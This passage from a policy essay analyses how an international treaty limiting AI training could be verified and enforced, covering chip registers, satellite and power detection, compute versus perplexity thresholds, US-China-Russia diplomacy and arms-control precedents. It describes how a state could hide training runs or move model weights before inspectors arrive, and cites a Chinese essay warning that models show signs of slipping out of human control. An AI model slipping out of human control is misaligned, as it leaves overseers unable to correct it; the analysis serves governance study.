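Sales and production records are the best place to start because few companies can make the parts. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories for the most advanced chips. They think tracking new chips from the factory, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires, would be more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

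Tracking new chips would not find the ones that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million of them to a company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. About a thousand of these would be enough for the 29-day run in the example.

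Smuggling would make the register less accurate every year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, which would give the owner of a randomly chosen chip a day or two to send it to a nearby embassy. A chip that had been smuggled abroad would be unlikely to arrive in time. The disruption should be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

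Chips can also answer signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within t seconds comes from a chip no more than

300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

away. A reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. This works only when the chip is connected, and somebody with control of the network could distort the result. But if several hundred registered chips stopped answering in the same week, inspectors would know where to go next.

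These are mostly American plans for policing American exports. Under a treaty, each side would have to be able to check the other. Chinese officials would want Nvidia's sales records, and American officials would want to know what China's own chip factories produce, which American sales records do not cover.

Large data centres are easy to find by satellite, mainly because of their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what is visible with the speed assumed in the example.

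| Size of site | Power | What shows from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, and the site fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 79 years |

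In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was tiny, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. But the test did not involve anyone trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that did try might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

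Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. At 1 megawatt, thousands of sites fit this pattern. A hidden project could also spread its training across several sites. Harack and colleagues include among their pessimistic assumptions that this will reduce efficiency only slightly.

The remaining option is to track people. According to Scher and Thiergart, only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. If thirty of them left their jobs in the same year and nobody could say where they had gone, that would be a better lead than most satellite images. Intelligence agencies could follow it up without the other state's permission, though they might not want to reveal how they got their information.

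Whistleblowers could help at any kind of site. Suppose 200 people worked on a secret project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them reported it would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If fear of prison cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, but Baker and colleagues make the general point that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

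### Better algorithms and the dispute over perplexity

Checking compliance gets harder as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of many AI tests on one scale to compare models from different years. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, while Scher and colleagues had assumed threefold. At the faster rate, the compute needed for the run in the example shrinks quickly.

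| Time after the treaty sets its ceiling | FLOP for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁴ | About 960 | 5 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²³ | About 160 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²² | About 27 | 50 days |

The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s to go undeclared. After two more years of improvement in training methods at this rate, someone who knew the improved methods could use a 16-H100 cluster to build, in less than two months, a model that the treaty was originally meant to prevent.

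New figures from Anthropic suggest the problem extends to the frontier. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation start at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

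At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ run in 290 days. Satellite detection becomes unreliable at roughly that size. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶. Both could be right, but a hidden project would also need methods as efficient as Anthropic's, so a treaty would depend partly on how well the leading developers guarded those methods.

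OpenAI has suggested measuring what a model has learned instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one half would lower the perplexity to 2, so lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would agree on a series of perplexity limits, and would pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

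A limit based on perplexity would catch a model that became more capable through better pretraining algorithms, which a compute limit would miss. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using perplexity as a limit. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. Kaplan argues that a perplexity limit would miss the gains from reinforcement learning and push companies to do more of it. Companies could also easily manipulate the measure.

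Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among models anyone can download, those at a fixed perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

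A more basic drawback of perplexity for a treaty is that inspectors can measure it only once a model exists, whereas they can count chips before a training run begins. They would also have to be sure the Laboratory had given them the real model, and they would need test texts the model had never seen. The neutral data centre could handle this for declared models, but nobody can measure the perplexity of a model hidden elsewhere.

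The two measures might work best together. A compute ceiling would still apply to everyone, and the Laboratory's perplexity results could show when to lower it. If the Laboratory's new models reached last year's perplexity with a sixth of the compute, a technical body would have evidence for cutting the ceiling to a sixth and would not have to guess the rate of progress in advance. But this would give the Laboratory a reason to make its new methods look less efficient than they were, so inspectors would need to re-run some of those tests too.

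### Whether one state-run developer is easier to check

With a single national developer, large training runs could lawfully happen in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to be easier when a country keeps its chips at fewer sites. If the Laboratory did all its work on three campuses, inspectors could live nearby, learn what normal activity looked like and get to know the staff. Their presence there would not help with commercial data centres or hidden sites.

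A single developer would also avoid some disputes about searching private property. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to demand a short-notice search, called a challenge inspection, of any site it suspects. Under the American law that implements the convention, if the owner of a private site refuses, the government must first get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. A foreign government might have to hand over its intelligence to satisfy an American court. If the Laboratory were a federal agency, the United States would own the buildings and could agree to inspections in advance.

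State ownership creates a different excuse for refusing inspections, though. The same law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, and a president could claim such a threat more easily for a government laboratory full of military models than for a paint factory. The implementing law for an AI treaty would have to leave this exception out, and senators would probably want to restore it.

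The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a state can hide behind a lawful organisation. By the time the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union had joined it and had also created Biopreparat, officially a civilian developer of vaccines and medicines, which it was using for secret weapons research. Tens of thousands of people worked there. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got their first detailed account from inside Biopreparat only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

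Biopreparat had good reason to employ microbiologists and buy fermenters, just as the Laboratory would have good reason to employ AI researchers and buy chips. If the Laboratory suddenly hired a hundred leading researchers for an unnamed project, it could call the project classified, and an employee who talked to a journalist might go to prison.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the comparison is not entirely fair to a treaty that does. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts kept them away from much of the equipment, but they still left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. Inspectors living on site since 1975 would have had many more chances to notice it.

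An AI treaty could make breaches harder to hide by giving the Laboratory's staff a legal right to speak privately to inspectors and protecting them from prosecution if they reported a breach. Baker and colleagues say a verification scheme has to solve the problem of states suppressing whistleblowers. The United States would have to let Chinese officials meet alone with the people who knew most about its best models. China would have to allow the same, and its government has even less experience of letting employees report wrongdoing to foreigners.

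## Including China and Russia

A treaty without China would achieve little, because Chinese companies could pass the ceiling within months of the United States accepting it. Russia is much further behind in AI and could not do the same today. The United States and China could therefore start without Russia, but they would need a way to keep it below the ceiling as training became cheaper.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

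During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The American text calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and schedules the exchange "in November 2026". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. This difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty would need a single definition.

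The channel has no published rules. American officials had proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. If someone stole a model from the Laboratory, the United States would not know whether it should call Beijing. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a memorandum could help if one side mistook an AI failure for an attack.

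In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and the accounts of what they agreed on AI differ:

- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
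- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention an agreement on military AI.
- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

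None of these accounts describes the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. The military understanding would also be hard to check. An officer who approves an AI system's target list in ten seconds is involved in the decision, and a foreign government could not tell whether the officer had read the list.

The two countries' 2026 agreements do not limit the size of a training run, the number of chips either country may own, or the research their companies may do, and they do not allow on-site inspections. In the six-stage route that Scher and colleagues sketched, these agreements would be part of the first stage, because neither government has promised to report its data centres or training runs to the other.

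An earlier agreement between the same two countries shows the weakness of such promises. In September 2015, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, a senior official at the National Security Agency had said publicly that China was well outside the agreement's terms. China denied this, and the agreement included no way to settle the dispute.

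The American government may not want the dialogue to lead to a treaty either. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's reasons to join

The most direct reason for China to join is that uncontrolled AI would endanger it too. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest language on the subject in any Chinese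 publication of such authority.

The essay is better evidence than a speech at a foreign summit, because its main readers are party officials. It shows that an official can now raise the danger without seeming disloyal. But it isn't a negotiating position, and a government that fears losing control of AI might build its own first and guard it closely.

China might also like a ceiling because it is behind. If the United States and China froze their models at signing, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the treaty lasted. A ceiling some way above both countries' models would let China catch up. China's position on nuclear weapons suggests that it cares about this difference. It has always refused to discuss three-way cuts with the United States and Russia. China has more than 600 warheads and each of the others more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare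 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). If all three gave up a third, China would have about 400 and the others about 3,300 each, leaving the ratio unchanged.

An equal ceiling on training would still leave the United States with more chips, so it could run more copies of an equally good model. If the Laboratory could run ten million copies and its Chinese counterpart one million, Chinese leaders might not feel they had caught up. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably ask about total computing power as well, the part of Goldstein and Salib's plan that would require the United States to give up the most.

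Chips are also the best thing the United States has to offer. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200. This chip does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Existing controls make Chinese AI slower and more expensive to build, but they don't give anyone the right to inspect a Chinese data centre. The United States could offer to license better chips for China's declared facilities, where inspectors could see how the owners used them.

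This offer may lose value. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If that industry caught up, the United States would have to offer something else.

### China's reasons to refuse

Many people in China see American talk of AI safety as a way to hold the country back. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race. They expected more American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

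The events of November will not have changed their minds. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the Americans wanted a limit on both countries or only a way to stay ahead.

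A Chinese official might worry about inspections. To show that it had no undeclared chips, China would have to reveal where its factories sent their output. If the treaty then collapsed, the United States would know which factories to sanction. China has accepted foreign inspectors in its chemical plants since 1997, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not object to inspection in principle. But it has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, and it may regard AI as closer to those weapons than to chemical plants.

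Another dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a normal technique when the two countries discussed it in July. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had come closer to American ones, but two people who knew the Chinese developers thought it was one of several reasons.

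The disagreement matters because a training ceiling would not stop distillation. If the Laboratory spent 10²⁷ FLOP on a model and a Chinese company copied many of its abilities with a hundredth of the compute, the company's run would be well under the ceiling. The United States could prevent this by not selling access to the Laboratory's best models. But if distillation helps China as much as the American official thinks, withholding access would remove one of China's cheapest ways to keep up, and Beijing would want something in return. A treaty could give the Chinese national developer limited access to American models below the frontier, in exchange for a ban on distilling from any model without permission. Companies would find it hard to detect careful violations, since someone collecting training data asks many of the same questions as an ordinary customer.

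### How ControlAI's ban could fail in the provinces

ControlAI's plan, as Miotti describes it, depends on each government stopping superintelligence on its own territory. That may be harder in China than its reputation for central control suggests. Provincial and city governments compete for investment and jobs, and their officials have sometimes protected businesses that Beijing had told them to close.

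China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a close parallel because miners, like AI developers, fill buildings with computers that use a lot of electricity. Beijing cracked down on mining in 2021, and Cambridge University researchers found that China's recorded share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero that summer but was back at about a fifth by January 2022. Miners had apparently moved to smaller or better hidden sites.

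China has also broken a treaty this way. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it had to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. In 2019 an international group of scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of a global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Nobody showed that the Chinese government had approved the production. It sent inspectors to factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

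Foreign scientists could detect CFC-11 because the gas drifts across borders, but a training run leaves no such trace. If officials in a western Chinese province let a local company use an undeclared data centre, the central government might not know, and China could breach the treaty without intending to.

The opposite problem is deliberate cheating by the central government. An independent regulator might refuse to approve a forbidden run, or a court might order its records opened. In China the regulator, the courts and most large data centre operators answer to the same party leadership. If that leadership wanted a secret run, no Chinese body could safely object. (American regulators aren't fully independent of the president either, but companies and journalists can take the government to court.)

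ControlAI's plan would work better in China if it relied less on regulators and more on things Beijing already controls and outsiders can count. China could require every factory to record where it sent each AI chip, and the state-owned grid companies to report any new site with the steady power use of a data centre. International inspectors would then visit randomly chosen provincial sites and report to Beijing and the treaty's other parties at the same time, so that neither city officials nor Beijing could hide a bad report from the others.

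A national developer would help Beijing stop provincial companies from doing frontier work, because that work would plainly be illegal. It would do nothing about deliberate cheating by Beijing, since the developer would belong to the same leadership. Only foreign inspection and intelligence could deal with that.

### When a laboratory looks like a weapons programme

If China merged its best AI researchers into one guarded institute, American analysts would probably call it a weapons programme. China has for years followed a policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian research to serve the armed forces. The Chinese government would be just as suspicious of an American National Laboratory with security clearances, classified projects and the National Security Agency as a customer.

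The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that one state's defensive measures can frighten another into arming, and that the danger is greatest when defensive and offensive preparations look alike. A national developer has this problem in an extreme form, because a treaty gives each state good reasons to guard its laboratory closely. The guards and vetted staff that keep dangerous models from criminals would also be present in a weapons programme.

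A small calculation shows why secrecy tells the other side so little, and what might tell it more. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Chinese institute is mainly a weapons programme. Guards would be equally likely either way, so seeing them should leave the estimate at 30 per cent. Now suppose that a peaceful institute would have a 90 per cent chance of giving correct notice of all its training runs for a year, and a weapons programme only a 40 per cent chance. If the notices all prove correct, the chance that it is a weapons programme falls to

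(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16 per cent.

If they do not, it rises to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72 per cent.

The figures are invented, but they suggest each developer should start with actions that would be awkward for a weapons programme, such as giving notice of its training runs or letting foreigners interview its staff.

The suspicion would also be partly correct, because both national developers would almost certainly supply their armed forces. Inspectors could not truthfully say that the other side's laboratory was civilian, only that its models were no larger than the treaty allowed. To make that finding reassuring, the two governments might put military applications in a separate organisation that received finished models and could not train its own.

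### Russia's models and chips

Russia is not a frontier AI power. In November 2025 Sber published GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which it uses about 36 billion for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters in use by six and by the amount of training text. If Sber trained the model on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), a plausible but assumed figure, it needed about

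6 × (3.6 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about half of Scher and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which appeared ten months earlier. Yandex saved computing power by building its early-2025 model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, on a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Russian companies have disclosed little about their computing power since 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States and its allies stopped selling it advanced chips. Yandex's Chervonenkis, the fastest Russian supercomputer in the late 2021 world ranking, had 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. At two fifths of their top speed, these chips would take about two months to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 16 years to complete one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

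Some chips have reached Russia since then. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers over five months. Each can hold eight top AI chips, so the shipments might have contained almost 9,000. A project that ran all of them at the speed of the H100s in the earlier examples could complete a 10²⁶ run in about eleven months. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's models released in 2026 took less computing than that. Russia could therefore get enough chips for a serious project. It probably lacks the methods, partly because many of its AI researchers left the country after 2022.

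Putin has said that Russia must not depend on foreign AI models. In July 2025 Russia joined the other BRICS countries, including China, in calling for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. However, Russia opposes new binding rules on military AI. In December 2024 it was one of three states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons.

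Putin also met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the three issued a joint declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister said the three countries would stay in touch at working level, and they could use those contacts to discuss AI.

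### Russia's treaty record and America's

Both Washington and Moscow say that the other side breaks arms control treaties, and each has some evidence.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested it over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over a short distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked lawful, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

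Russia denied that its 9M729 missile could fly more than 480 kilometres, and put one on display in January 2019. American officials did not attend because a display could not show the missile's range. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had travelled more than 1,200 kilometres, which would mean the American accusation was correct.

Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that, Russia said, could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials replied that the launchers lacked the necessary equipment. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, it fired a ground-launched cruise missile in California from a launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's complaint harder to dismiss, though it did not prove that the launchers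 in Romania had violated the treaty.

The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had a routine way to settle these arguments. An AI treaty should have inspections for as long as its limits apply. It also needs a rule against combining lawful steps to exceed the limit, because the Laboratory could otherwise train a model up to the ceiling and then continue training it as a supposedly new project. Inspectors should add up all the computing that went into a model, including what went into any earlier model it was built on.

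The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying that Western sanctions and visa rules would keep its inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The United States said that Russian inspectors could travel and, in January 2023, declared Russia in violation of the treaty. A month later Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming American support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding some of its own data. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

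Russia also had an older complaint that it could not confirm whether the United States had made some submarine launchers and bombers unable to carry nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might cause a similar dispute if the United States said it had switched off some chips and Russia wanted proof that they could not be switched on again. The quarrel over visas is easier to prevent, because the parties could agree that inspectors would travel on the inspectorate's own aircraft and documents, whatever sanctions were in force.

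Russia says it withdrew its ratification of the Test-Ban Treaty in 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States, which never ratified it. Russia remains a signatory and has said that it will not test unless the United States does. American officials have claimed since 2019 that Russia probably carried out very small nuclear tests in secret, which Russia denies. In October 2025 Trump said that he had ordered American nuclear testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Putin then asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

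The United States also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020. Russia left Open Skies a year later. The Iran nuclear deal may matter most to Beijing and Moscow, because both took part in it. President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Chinese and Russian negotiators could expect a future American president to leave an AI treaty even if their countries kept every rule.

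On this record, the United States has more often left agreements openly, while Russia has more often stayed in them and, if the American accusations are right, broken them in secret. Secret violations would be the greater danger under an AI treaty, because the other parties know when a state withdraws openly, but a state cheating in secret might finish training a forbidden model before anybody noticed.

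### Three ways to bring in Russia

| Path | What would bind Russia | What inspectors could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding party | The treaty, from its first day | Enter Russian sites at once | Russia could delay or block decisions |
| Later member | The treaty, once Russia joined | Enter Russian sites after that | Russia could build up first, or hold out for a better offer |
| Non-party under chip controls | Nothing in the treaty | Watch from outside | Success would depend on the chip sellers, including China |

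As a founding party, Russia would have legal duties from the start. Sber's data centres would be open to inspectors, and a Russian training run above the ceiling would clearly be a breach. Russia would also find it harder to present the treaty as a deal between two superpowers at everyone else's expense.

Russia's membership would make the treaty slower to run and harder to approve. Suppose that each founder had a veto and an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a proposed change to the ceiling. Two founders would agree on 64 per cent of changes (0.8²), and three on 51 per cent (0.8³). Majority voting would avoid this, but then China and Russia could outvote the United States. Russian inspectors would also gain access to the Laboratory, while Russia would have much less for American inspectors to see.

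The Senate would probably object as well. Reuters reported that Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". A treaty that gave Putin equal control over American AI while the war in Ukraine continued would struggle to get 67 votes.

If Russia joined later, the United States and China could write the rules and test the inspections first, but Russia might use the delay to advance its own AI development. France and China already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Both built up their arsenals before joining in 1992, and an AI treaty could not wait 24 years for Russia.

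The founders could encourage Russia to join early by making an offer that shrank the longer it waited. For example, they might let it buy 50,000 advanced chips for declared facilities if it joined in the first year, 25,000 in the second and none after that. Russia would have to list its existing chips and admit inspectors before it received any new chips. The United States and its allies would have to relax their sanctions to allow the sales, and they might refuse while the war in Ukraine continued. Without a reward like this, Russia would gain little by joining, because its developers are far below any ceiling that the United States and China would consider.

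If Russia stayed outside, the treaty would not bind it, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them. A large Russian training run would therefore not be a breach, even if the parties considered it dangerous. The parties' main means of pressure would be to stop Russia from getting chips or renting them abroad.

Such controls would slow Russia down but would not keep it below the ceiling forever. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, a model that takes 9,000 chips today would take about 1,500 a year from now and 250 in two years, if Russian developers learned the new methods. By then the parties would depend on spies and satellites to find a project small enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

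The effectiveness of the controls would depend on China. The United States and its allies try to keep chips from Russia, but Chinese companies remain free to sell it their own. Under a treaty that barred sales to non-parties, China would have to stop those sales and police the traders who move American chips through Hong Kong. That would be a sacrifice for a government that calls Russia a close partner, so it would be better evidence of China's commitment than anything the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen.

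It seems best for the United States and China to begin alone, impose chip controls on Russia from the first day, and offer it membership on terms that get worse each year. This would give Russia a reason to join. Before joining, Russia could promise to give notice of its largest training runs in return for access to the treaty's technical meetings. It would give up little by doing so while those runs were small.

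The same approach could apply to other countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with states that had not joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined, partly because the parties made nearly all the chemicals that other countries needed. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands similarly control the supply of advanced chips. India or the United Arab Emirates could stay outside the treaty and keep the chips it already had, but it could not replace them when they wore out. The parties would need to watch friendly non-parties as closely as hostile ones, because an American or Chinese company seeking to do forbidden work abroad would be more likely to choose a country with good data centres than one under sanctions.

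## Breach, enforcement and withdrawal

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that the American Laboratory has put 20,000 undeclared AI chips in a building in Nevada. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. The other parties would have to respond before the run finished, and the United States might have a vote at nearly every step of that response.

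### From suspicion to a finding

Under the draft treaties from *If Anyone Builds It* and Scher and colleagues, the response to a suspected breach starts with a demand for an explanation. Any party can make one, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to answer. No state can block this step, but a government in breach could claim that the suspected building holds a cloud company's servers.

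China could then request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's council approved, the United States would have to open the building within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. Both countries would have to accept the inspectors, so the drafts call for lists of approved people. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

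Nobody could easily remove 20,000 chips in a day under those conditions, but staff could move the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes. Over a connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits a second, copying it would take

(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or less than half an hour. Inspectors could prove that the site existed and still not know where the model had gone.

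The two drafts differ mainly in who takes the decisions.

| Step | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Any party | Any party |
| Challenge inspection | Eight of the 15 council members | The United States and China together |
| Finding of a violation | Council majority | The United States and China together |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, call for sanctions | Council majority | The United States and China together |
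| Binding United Nations sanctions | Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto | The same |
| Forcible "protective action" | Any party alone, with council review afterwards | The same |

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States veto an inspection of its own building but give it no vote on whether China attacked that building. A veto meant to protect the Laboratory could therefore leave China to choose between doing nothing and using force.

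The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it within 12 hours. In a council of two, the equivalent would be that an inspection goes ahead unless both members object. The convention's rule is untested, though, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Protecting the finding itself from a veto is harder. If the accused state lost its vote in a two-member council, its accuser would be the only judge. Technical experts could instead publish a finding without any vote by governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did something similar after Russian vetoes in 2017 ended a United Nations investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. Its members voted by 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify the attackers. The staff concluded that the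 Syrian air force was responsible for several attacks, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after some of the attacks. A response that slow would come long after the five-month Nevada run had finished.

### When the government gave the order

If a private company had rented the Nevada building, the US government could raid it, prosecute the managers and invite the inspectors in. A quick prosecution would also be some evidence that the government was not involved. With a state-owned Laboratory, the attorney general would answer to the president who might have ordered the run, and the five-day explanation would come from the main suspect.

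The liability clause suggested earlier would make the United States responsible whether an engineer had acted alone or the president had ordered the run. The other parties would still need to know which had happened, because the remedy would differ. A new director and better controls might be enough if an engineer were at fault, but replacing the director would not stop the president from giving the same orders again.

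China could ask the United States to take steps that would be easier for an innocent government than a guilty one, such as switching off the chips within a day, putting the site's records under joint seal, and letting staff speak to inspectors alone. A refusal would not prove guilt, since the building might hold military secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it would justify stronger measures.

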